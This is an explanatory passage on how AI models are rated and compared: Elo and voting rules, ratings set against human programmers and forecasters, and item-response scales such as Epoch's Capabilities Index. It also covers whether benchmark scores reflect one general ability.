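Plain averaging reduced the error fastest when the tasks mostly produced similar rankings, and proportional representation did best when the rankings varied more. On Atari, averaging fell from one of the best methods to the worst. The researchers had rescaled every game's scores to run from 0 to 100, but one enormous score can still leave all the other agents' scores close together at the bottom of the scale. Elo ignores the size of a win, so it probably avoided this problem.

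Soft Condorcet Optimization adjusts ratings so that they disagree with the data on fewer pairs of agents. It won clearly on Atari, but the test somewhat favored it. Nobody knows the true order of the Atari agents, so Lanctot and colleagues judged the results against the order that disagrees least with the rankings from the individual games, which is close to what the method is designed to find.

They also tested duplicates by adding eight near-copies of randomly chosen agents. Elo's error on the original eight rose from 0.009 to 0.017, partly because the same number of rounds covered twice as many agents. Elo still did better than most of the election rules. Batch Nash averaging, which in theory should ignore copies, had the largest error, at 0.178.

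This is a good reply to the claim that Elo's theoretical flaws make it useless. Elo was never far behind the best general-purpose alternative, and methods with better guarantees often needed more data. But the synthetic tests all start from one true order, so they measure how quickly Elo recovers that order, not how well it works when no such order exists. Spreading eight copies at random is also a much milder test than adding nine copies of the same agent.

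### How often real agents form cycles

The best recent evidence comes from *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which reports on Kaggle's contests between models selected in February 2026. In one of the games, Werewolf, eight players talk and vote to find the two werewolves among them. The head-to-head records from all 31,472 Werewolf games contained no cycles. Samples of 1,000 of those games contained about two cycles on average, so many of the cycles that appear in small datasets are probably noise. Elo's ranking was also consistent with that of a game-theoretic method designed for games with several roles, though that method separated the leaders more clearly.

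The poker results were less consistent, and any ranking of these models leaves out a good deal about who beats whom. GPT-5.2 had a winning record against all nine opponents. GPT-5 mini lost by far the most chips overall, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished two places higher. Grok 4 came third in chips with a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, because it won very large numbers of chips from some opponents.

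Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker. If each game counts as one vote, and only the eight models that played all three are compared, the majorities form a consistent order with Gemini 3 Pro first, Gemini 3 Flash second and GPT-5.2 third. Adding two more versions of poker with the same results would give poker three of the five votes and put GPT-5.2 first. For these models, the choice of games affects the ranking more than cycles do.

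*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for cycles when the voters are different measures of performance. It used HELM's results on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and combined measures of accuracy, running time and answer length. Majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, against 67% for random rankings. The order was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy plus time and length. When the researchers searched specifically for cycles among accuracy and efficiency measures, they found one in 51 of the 57 subjects. So cycles are easier to find when a leaderboard combines conflicting goals than when its measures capture much the same thing.

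AI judges can also be inconsistent, preferring answer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a particular risk for leaderboards such as AlpacaEval that compare every model with one fixed baseline, because a judge's quirk about that baseline can move a model up or down. To reduce this risk, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared each of 20 models with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the results. With both methods corrected for answer length, the new ranking agreed slightly better with Chatbot Arena's human votes, raising one measure of rank correlation by 1.4 percentage points and another by 4.2. Bradley-Terry ratings assume transitivity, but they still helped here because they averaged the judge's quirks over many opponents.

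Anyone with the full results can check a leaderboard by comparing each pair's actual win rate with the rate their ratings predict. Large gaps that persist as more games are played would suggest real cycles or some other failure of the model, and a single rating per agent can't correct them.

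## Scores measured against human competitors

Ratings based on contests between AI agents can't show how strong the whole pool is. One way around this is to enter an agent in a contest with people who already have ratings, which places it on their scale. A rating of 1900 then means that the agent did about as well as people rated 1900 in that kind of contest, under the conditions it was given. Most such ratings come from programming contests, where computers mark the entries.

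### From a rank to a rating

Two contest sites, Codeforces and AtCoder, provide most of the data. An agent attempts a contest's problems either live or later, in a simulation with similar limits. Its score gives it a rank among the people who entered. A formula converts that rank into a performance score, adjusted for the strength of the field, and the performance scores from many contests combine into a rating.

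For Codeforces, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, find the agent's score in each contest by solving this equation:

agent's rank = sum, over all the people who entered, of 1 / (1 + 10^((agent − person)/400))

Each term is the Elo probability that one person finishes ahead of the agent. A computer adjusts the agent's rating until the sum equals its actual rank. For example, an agent might come 25th in a contest with 100 people, half rated 1200 and half rated 1600. The sum would be about 30 if the agent were rated 1600 and about 21 if it were rated 1700. It equals 25 at 1649, which is the agent's score.

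An agent in 25th place has only 24 people ahead of it, and using 24 instead of 25 in the formula gives a rating of 1660. The change makes little difference in the middle of the rankings but matters at the top. A winner has nobody ahead of it, so it would get an infinite rating, as any undefeated competitor would. The CodeElo version gives a winner in this field about 2290, whether it won narrowly or easily.

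Quan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, tested 33 models on 54 contests from 2024 and averaged the scores. They submitted the answers to Codeforces, which marked them with its hidden tests. Each model had eight tries at a problem and received no time penalty, because they assumed it would answer within a minute. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 1578, better than 89% of human competitors, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored 1261. All the other models ranked in the bottom quarter of human competitors. The average hides large differences between contests, since o1-mini scored 1906 in one of the easier divisions and 1197 in the hardest contests tested.

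OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a simulation of 12 harder Codeforces contests. GPT-4o received a rating of 808, o1 received 1673 and o3 received 2724, which put o3 in the top 0.2% of human competitors. o3 could submit ten solutions per problem, chosen from 1,162 candidates. Codeforces gives more points for faster answers, so OpenAI had to assume a speed for o3. It gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed tries. Using o3's real speed on a large cluster would have produced a higher rating.

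These choices can matter as much as the model. OpenAI also tested o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training for contests. It scored 1807 on its own, 2092 when a filter removed solutions that failed the public tests, and 2214 with a full system for choosing among candidates. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of the permitted 50, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

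### One exceptional result

AtCoder also runs heuristic contests, in which nobody knows the best possible answer and programs compete to get as close as they can. A typical problem is to find a short route for a set of deliveries. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), developed with AtCoder, turns 40 of these contests into a benchmark. It reports both an agent's average performance score and its AtCoder rating, but strongly recommends the average.

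Their first reason is that one exceptional result can inflate the rating. AtCoder wants people to take risks and to enter contests even when they don't expect to do well, so its rating rewards high scores without penalising low ones. A simplified version might give the best of four results half the weight, the second best a quarter and the other two an eighth each. An agent that scores 2400 once and 1200 three times would then be rated 1800, while one that scores 1500 every time would be rated 1500, even though both average 1500.

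The second reason is that AI systems face a fixed set of problems and can't skip contests that look unpromising. There is no need to discourage skipping, so the rating adds little to the average.

OpenAI's o4-mini-high, given four hours per problem to refine its programs, earned a rating of 2104, in the top 11.8% of human competitors. Its average performance was 1520, only in the top 22.3%. It scored 2400 or more on 5% of the problems, slightly above the 4% for people with similar ratings. But it scored 1600 or more on only 32.5% of them, compared with 56.2% for those people. That share was closer to the share for people rated between 1600 and 1700.

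Imajuku and colleagues also scored the same runs on a smaller set of ten problems. On that set, o4-mini-high's average was 1411, not far below its average on all 40, but its rating was 1386, 718 points below its rating on all 40. Most of that difference probably comes from having ten chances at a high score instead of 40.

### AI in first place

All those models are now old. In 2025 an OpenAI system came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho) in AtCoder's heuristic world final. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to enter the algorithm final, which requires exact solutions.

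In 2026 OpenAI won both the heuristic and algorithm contests at AtCoder. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they thought would favour people, and Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score. In the algorithm final, the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it finished with 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. The system had no internet access and took about three hours on one of the problems.

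Nvidia's Nemotron outscored every human contestant on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600, while the top human contestant scored 498.27. The system worked during the olympiad under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

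AI now outperforms the best people in these contests, so a scale based on human ranks has saturated, as benchmarks do. Points can still distinguish systems for a while, but OpenAI's system solved every problem in the algorithm final, which leaves little room for a better system to score higher.

### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting contests ask for the probabilities of future events, such as whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a given date. A common way to score the answers is the skill score, which measures error relative to a reference forecast:

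skill score = 1 − (forecaster's error / reference forecast's error)

Skill scores often use the Brier score as their measure of error. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative score is worse than the reference.

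If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 70% and 40%, and only the first two happen, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.16, which average 0.097. If the reference forecast is 50% for each event, its error is 0.25 and the forecaster's skill score is 0.61. If the reference is instead a prediction market that gave 70%, 70% and 40%, its error is 0.113 and the skill score is only 0.15.

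A forecaster can seem skilled or unskilled depending on the reference it is compared with. ForecastBench, a public benchmark, gives forecasters the market price on some of its questions. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, found in the post *The Copier Line* that 442 of the benchmark's forecasters had done worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested.

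Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI with people more directly by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answer the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The ten bots are those that did best on a separate set of questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are chosen. Each team's forecast is usually the median of its members' forecasts.

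The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave that outcome 61% and the bots gave it 50%, the professionals lead by 20 points.

That was roughly their average lead in the second quarter of 2025, which was 20.03 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving 50.13% to what happened when the other team gave 50%. The summer lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

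The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be noise, but the latest results don't prove that the teams are equal. The spring round had 99 shared questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

The age of the human results matters too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' results come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving and answering new questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer,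 but the objection is sound, because comparing forecasts made two years apart requires an estimate of how hard each set of questions was. Metaculus avoids this problem by having the human and AI teams answer the same questions in the same season.

### As able as a top human?

A rating that matches a top programmer's is evidence that an agent would get similar results in similar contests. The further conclusion that the agent is as able as the programmer relies on what else is true of people with that rating. Someone rated 2700 on Codeforces has usually spent years programming, and has probably also learned to find faults in unfamiliar code and to notice when a problem makes no sense. Contests don't test these skills directly, but among people they tend to go with a high rating.

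In an AI, skill at programming contests need not come with skill at the rest of a programmer's job. Ginsburg trained Nemotron models on 22,000 selected contest problems. This training raised a small model's score on the 2025 IOI problems from 130 to 291 points, and a procedure for testing and refining many solutions raised the score to 468. Neither step requires the model to get better at other parts of the job.

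Even within contests, an AI can have a different pattern of strengths from people with the same rating. Codeforces rates its problems on the same scale as people. By the Elo formula, someone with o3's rating of 2724 should solve a problem rated 2000 about 98% of the time and one rated 3400 about 2% of the time. In OpenAI's simulation, o3 failed a problem rated 2000 and solved one rated 3400. Only one of its 1,162 candidate solutions to the easier problem was correct, against 143 for the harder one, so the failure wasn't just bad luck in choosing what to submit.

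Metaculus found something similar in spring 2026. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were close.

An AI agent can write far more programs than a person could in the same time. In four hours, o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs for a single AtCoder problem, and an agent that Imajuku and colleagues built wrote about 1,000. Their agent averaged 2285 in short contests, which last about four hours, but only 1474 in long ones, where people have a week or more to develop better ideas. Writing so many programs is a real advantage, and it should carry over to any job where a computer can score each attempt quickly, but it helps much less where a person has to check every attempt.

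A rating can also understate a model's ability. Quan and colleagues say their limit of eight tries may make the models' ratings slightly too low, and a top human programmer may be unable to do many things that a general-purpose model does easily.

Some evidence suggests that contest skill carries over to other programming. Between o1 and o3, the Codeforces rating rose by 1,051 points and the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix, rose by about 23 percentage points. But the gain per rating point varies. Between o1-preview and o1, the rating rose by 415 points while the pass rate on HackerRank Astra, a set of project-style coding tasks, rose by only 3 percentage points. Three models from one company are too few to establish how closely the skills are related, particularly since each new model also had more training of other kinds.

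## Ability and difficulty on one scale

A rating based on human contestants stops working once an agent beats all of them. A scale that uses tasks as opponents can keep working as long as people can write harder tasks. It needs only agents' test scores, without human competitors or contests between agents. The hard part is putting tests that different agents took on the same scale.

### From a score to a position

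In Rasch's model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the test taker's ability, C, and the task's difficulty, D. Statisticians call it the one-parameter model, because difficulty is the only thing that varies between tasks. Rearranging its formula turns a success rate p into a distance on the scale:

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50% means the agent's ability equals the task's difficulty. A rate of 88% means odds of about 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, so the agent is about 2 units above the task. A rate of 27% means it is about 1 unit below.

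The two-parameter model adds the discrimination, α, which can differ from task to task. Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks, with the model's score in place of a chance of success:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is Rasch's S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). If α is 1, a score of 88% still means 2 units above the benchmark and 27% still means 1 unit below. If α is 2, the same scores mean 1 unit above and half a unit below.

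A benchmark's α, which Epoch calls its slope, depends largely on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model goes from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short stretch of the scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

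A model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models close to its difficulty level, but it covers a narrower range of ability.

### Linking two models through a third

Suppose model A took only benchmark X and scored 88%, while model B took only benchmark Y and scored 27%. A third model, L, took both and scored 73% on X and 5% on Y. Let α be 1 for both benchmarks, and let the difficulty of X be zero.

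- A is at 2, because 88% means 2 units above X.
- L is at 1, because 73% means 1 unit above X.
- Y is at about 4, because L's 5% means that L is about 3 units below it.
- B is at about 3, because 27% means 1 unit below Y.

So B comes out 1 unit stronger than A, although A's score was more than three times as high. The model also predicts that B would score about 95% on X and that A would score about 12% on Y. Running the two missing tests would check these predictions.

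This link is weak because it depends on a very low score. If L had scored 2% on Y instead of 5%, a difference of three questions in 100, Y would be almost 1 unit harder and B almost 1 unit stronger. Near the middle of the curve, the same three-question difference, from 50% to 53%, would move the estimate by only 0.12 units.

The example also assumed that α is 1 for Y, which L's single score can't confirm. If Y's α were 2, L would be only about 1.5 units below Y, and B half a unit below it. B would then be at about 2, level with A instead of ahead of it. Estimating a benchmark's difficulty and discrimination together requires scores from several models of different strengths.

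L could also be unusually bad at whatever Y tests, which would make the estimates of Y's difficulty and B's ability too high. These estimates all assume that one ability is enough, but *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilds Epoch's index with four.

### How Epoch builds the index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the ECI. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with fewer than four scores. Google DeepMind, whose models the index rates, funded the paper and supplied two of its authors. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as Epoch's own independent product and gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

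Some scores come from Epoch's own tests, which use a consistent set-up for all models. Others come from developers' reports and outside leaderboards, where prompts and scaffolds vary. When a model had several scores on one benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues took the highest. They left out scaffolds built for a single benchmark, such as the many tuned for SWE-bench Verified, because few of these are run on other benchmarks. So the ECI mostly describes models in fairly ordinary set-ups and may understate what the best agent built on a model can do. Epoch AI also leaves out Elo-type results, because its formula only works with scores between 0 and 1.

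In the original version, every capability and difficulty starts at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then adjusts these numbers to make the sum of the squared errors in predicting all 1,324 scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation doesn't use release dates or the computing power that went into training, so the steady rise in estimated capabilities over time comes from the scores alone.

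Like a contest rating, the ECI scale needs a zero point. It also needs a unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

The public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model halfway between them gets 140. The same model can score very differently on different benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 scored 78% on a practice version of the AIME, a school mathematics contest, and 19% on FrontierMath, which is much harder.

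Ho and colleagues measured a typical error of about 10 percentage points for the fit. A straight-line ramp from 0% to 100% fit the data just as well as the S-shaped curve, so the data give little reason to prefer either.

### The Bayesian version and the latest scores

In November 2026 Epoch reported that it had replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch made the change to better justify its estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly.

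The formula for the expected score is the same, but the computer now generates thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes instead of looking for a single best set. Sets that explain the scores well come up more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across the sets, and the range that contains the middle 90% of its values shows the uncertainty. The two models that fix the scale have no uncertainty, so every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

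The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so noisier benchmarks have less influence. It assumes the noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%.

Epoch can compare two models by counting the sets in which one is ahead of the other. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch's standard run produces 4,000 sets, so 72% means Astra was ahead of Opus 5.5 in roughly 2,880 of them.

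Comparing the two models within each set is more informative than checking whether their uncertainty ranges overlap. Each set rates both models against the same benchmark difficulties, so errors in those difficulties largely cancel out. For example, if a benchmark that both models took is harder than Epoch's best estimate, both deserve higher ratings, but the gap between them hardly changes. The 72% still depends on Epoch's choice of benchmarks and on the assumption of a single ability, and it is not the probability that Astra will do better on a particular job.

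The change of method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. Bogaart and colleagues put Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, at a record 174, with GPT-6 Astra next at 169. On a benchmark of difficulty 169 with ARC-AGI's slope, Claude Fable 5.2 would be expected to score 74% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. With WeirdML's slope, the expected scores would be 60% and 50%.

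An earlier post, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra's score as 166. Epoch refits all the models together whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. ECI values are best compared when they are taken from the leaderboard on the same day.

### What to do with a score of 100%

The curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so a perfect score doesn't fit anywhere on it, which is the same problem as with the undefeated player. Epoch handles this by clipping scores before fitting, changing 100% to 99.9% and 0% to 0.1%.

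The choice of 99.9% is somewhat arbitrary, and it can affect the ratings. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model scoring 99% is about 22 points above the benchmark, one scoring 99.9% is about 33 points above, and one scoring 99.99% is about 44 points above. A perfect score is compatible with all three. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 17 November 2026) raised this objection.

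This problem affected the old method much less. If it predicted 98% and the model scored 100%, the squared error was tiny whether the computer recorded the score as 99.9% or 100%. In the new version, small differences near the top count for more, because a benchmark with a typical error of 10 percentage points around a score of 50% has a typical error of only about 2 points around 99%. The upward pull of a near-perfect score also grows with its log-odds, which are 4.6 at 99%, 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%. Moving the clipping point closer to 100% therefore raises a model's rating even when its answers are the same.

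Epoch requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, which limits the effect because those scores constrain the model's rating. But a qualifying model's perfect scores still count, and the strongest models probably have the most of them. If a different clipping point raised the estimate for GPT-5, the scale would have to shift to keep GPT-5 at 150, which would change other models' ratings too.

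Even without clipping, scores near the top of a benchmark are poor evidence of ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the ECI. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath gives an estimate of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75 points, while a score of 95% gives 176, plus or minus 4 points. To place the next generation of models accurately, Epoch needs benchmarks that those models often fail.

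### Thin overlap

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only 19% of the 6,802 possible. The average model had scores on about seven benchmarks. They estimated 253 separate numbers from this data.

Scores aren't missing at random. Researchers mostly test new models on new benchmarks, so comparing old models with new ones depends on the models that were tested on both old and new benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the group prioritizes testing leading models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier.

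Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most scores are low, like L's 5% in the earlier example, and a few questions can change the estimate a lot. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks, which would also affect model ratings that depend heavily on them.

To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, they ran 100 trials, each time dropping some benchmarks at random and fitting the rest. With all the data, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale. In 95% of the trials, the estimate was between 0.43 and 0.64. They also included models with fewer scores, which left most ratings much the same but produced more outliers. These results are reassuring about the overall trend, but less so about a single model that has only four or five scores.

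Developers can also choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI accepts that this could bias the index, but says that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the risk because they include unfavorable results. Ho and colleagues tested for this bias by fitting the index separately to benchmarks that leading developers report and to those they don't. Models were rated 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p-values between 0.1 and 0.37), but the test used only nine benchmarks of one kind and ten of the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias.

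### From whole benchmarks to single test cases

Item response theory normally works with individual questions, but the ECI treats each benchmark as one item. MMLU has about 16,000 questions but contributes only one average score per model. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. This is like adding a copy of an agent to a contest pool. The Bayesian version gives noisy benchmarks less weight, but it would still treat the two halves as separate evidence.

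Ho and colleagues chose averages because results for individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks, and they wanted to cover a wide range of subjects and difficulties. That is a reasonable trade-off for an index meant to cover several years. They suggest collecting question-level results next, which could also help with clipping. A fit that included the number of questions could treat 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000 as stronger evidence than 50 out of 50, instead of recording both as 99.9%.

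AGI-Elo rates agents and test cases on one scale by treating each attempt at a test case as a "match" between the two. Sun and colleagues started every agent and test case at 1500, with an uncertainty of 350 points. They ran the matches in random order and updated both ratings after each one, using a method based on Glicko. Where a dataset awards partial credit, they converted the result to a score between 0 and 1. The method gives all test cases the same discrimination, so it is Rasch's model in Elo units.

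Each dataset has its own rating scale, so a 2000 in one row of this table can't be compared with a 2000 in another. The last column gives the average difference between predicted and actual scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, after grouping cases of similar difficulty.

| Dataset | Task | Test cases | Agents | Best AI model | Hardest case | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Classifying photos | 50,000 | 20 | 2035 | 2390 | 0.048 |
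| COCO | Locating objects in photos | 4,952 | 20 | 1746 | 2133 | 0.017 |
| MMLU | Answering academic questions | 13,957 | 20 | 2159 | 2446 | 0.066 |
| LiveCodeBench | Writing programs | 880 | 20 | 1940 | 2263 | 0.045 |
| Waymo | Predicting how traffic will move | 44,097 | 7 | 1690 | 2014 | 0.035 |
| NAVSIM | Planning a car's path | 12,147 | 7 | 2041 | 2273 | 0.055 |

The ratings make it possible to describe progress case by case. AlexNet (2012), rated 1586, had at least an even chance of being correct on 64% of ImageNet images. For ConvNeXt-Large (2022), rated 2035, that share was about 85%.

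Among the NAVSIM agents, Sun and colleagues rated a human driver at 2252 and the best AI model at 2041. On an easy case rated 1099, the formula predicts a score above 99% for both. On the hardest case, it predicts 47% for the driver and 21% for the model.

Sun and colleagues also calculate how far each model is from mastering a dataset, which they define as reaching a chosen expected score on its hardest case. For an expected score of 50%, the best AI models fell short by 233 to 387 points. An expected score of 99% requires another 798 points, so those gaps grow to between 1,031 and 1,185.

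The prediction errors are small, but they are weak evidence that the ratings would predict new results. The final figures compare the ratings with the same matches used to calculate them, and averaging over groups of cases hides errors on individual cases. The agents' ratings also ranked them almost exactly as their average scores did, with correlations of at least 0.9985. When every agent has attempted every case, Rasch's model gives the same ranking as the pass rates, whether or not it describes the agents well. Every agent here had attempted essentially every case, so the close agreement is little support for the method, although Sun and colleagues treat it as support. The ratings for the test cases are more useful than those for the agents.

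Those ratings are least reliable for the hardest cases, which determine the gap to mastery. If all 20 models fail a case, a plain fit would give it infinite difficulty. AGI-Elo gives it a finite rating because the rating starts at 1500 and stops rising when there are no more models to compare it with. The 355-point gap on ImageNet therefore depends partly on the starting values and the number of models. Ratings are much better supported for cases that some models pass and others fail.

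## One general ability or several

AGI-Elo keeps a separate scale for each dataset, but the ECI uses a single ability rating to explain each model's scores on tasks as different as visual puzzles and software repair. Psychologists have long debated whether one ability can explain people's results on different kinds of tests, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

### What a general factor is

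In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. They summarize it with a general factor, a single score that accounts for as much of the tests' shared variation as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) says this factor usually accounts for 40–60% of all the variation in people's test scores.

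A common way to find such a factor is principal component analysis (PCA). It puts the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between test takers. This sum is the first component. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For 12 tests, the share is 8% if the tests are unrelated and 82% if they all correlate at 0.8.

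A high share means that one number can reproduce most of the differences between these test takers on these tests, but a single ability need not cause those differences. Suppose half the models in a pool are old and average 20% on both a coding test and a medical test, while the other half are new and average 80% on both. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two scores are uncorrelated. Across the whole pool, the two tests still correlate at 0.9, and the first component explains 95% of the variation. Among the new models alone, it explains 50%, the lowest share possible with two tests. Developers who worked on coding and medicine separately, and improved both, would produce this pattern.

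### Opposite strengths, equal scores

Suppose agent A passes 80% of coding tasks and 50% of research tasks, while agent B passes 50% of coding tasks and 80% of research tasks. On a benchmark with 50 tasks of each kind, each passes 65 tasks, so Rasch's model gives them the same rating.

If 20 of the research tasks are replaced with coding tasks, A passes 71 tasks and B passes 59. A then leads by 92 Elo points, assuming all the tasks of each kind are equally hard. Replacing 20 of the original coding tasks with research tasks would put B ahead by 92. Neither agent has changed, and a reader couldn't tell from any of the three results that A is 241 points stronger than B at coding and 241 points weaker at research.

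Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may also get a low score on the ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

### How much benchmarks have in common

In an early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. By Krakauer's account, the factor explained about 66% of the variation. Burnell and colleagues (2023) instead found three factors in 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight in 60. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, points out that the number of factors found depends as much on the rule for deciding which to keep as on the data.

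Zhu's own, more recent data come from a July 2026 leaderboard and cover 96 model configurations, all scored on the same 12 benchmarks. The first component explained 79.4% of the variation, and a comparison with random data did not support a second factor.

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The figure is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But Epoch cautions that a wide range of release dates pushes these correlations up, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

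Removing the effect of release date weakens the general factor but doesn't eliminate it. When Krakauer did this for 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, a related measure fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty was large enough that the true fall could be zero. So even among models released at about the same time, a model that is good at one thing tends to be good at many others.

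Krakauer also suggests that the factor is weakening as models specialise. Its share was 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The second group has only four models, too few to establish a trend, and Zhu's larger and later sample shows no such drop.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a PCA of the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it was close to a plain average of the benchmark scores.

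The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Its weights were positive on tests of office work and computer use, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative on VideoMME, a test of video understanding (−0.35), and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on it were versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest, including GPT-5, were from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

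PCA makes the second component uncorrelated with the first, so it shows which kinds of task a model is good at relative to its general level. A low score on this component therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 was bad at using computers.

Epoch describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. One way to tell them apart would be to test models on a task that no developer had prepared for, since generally strong models should be expected to do well on it only in the deep world. Such a test is hard to design because outsiders don't know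 what was in the training data.

Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models weren't exceptional at advanced maths. Calling the evidence slight seems about right, since the result is borderline. Epoch filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar models, which may have made models look more alike than they are. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

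### Why people may have a different general factor

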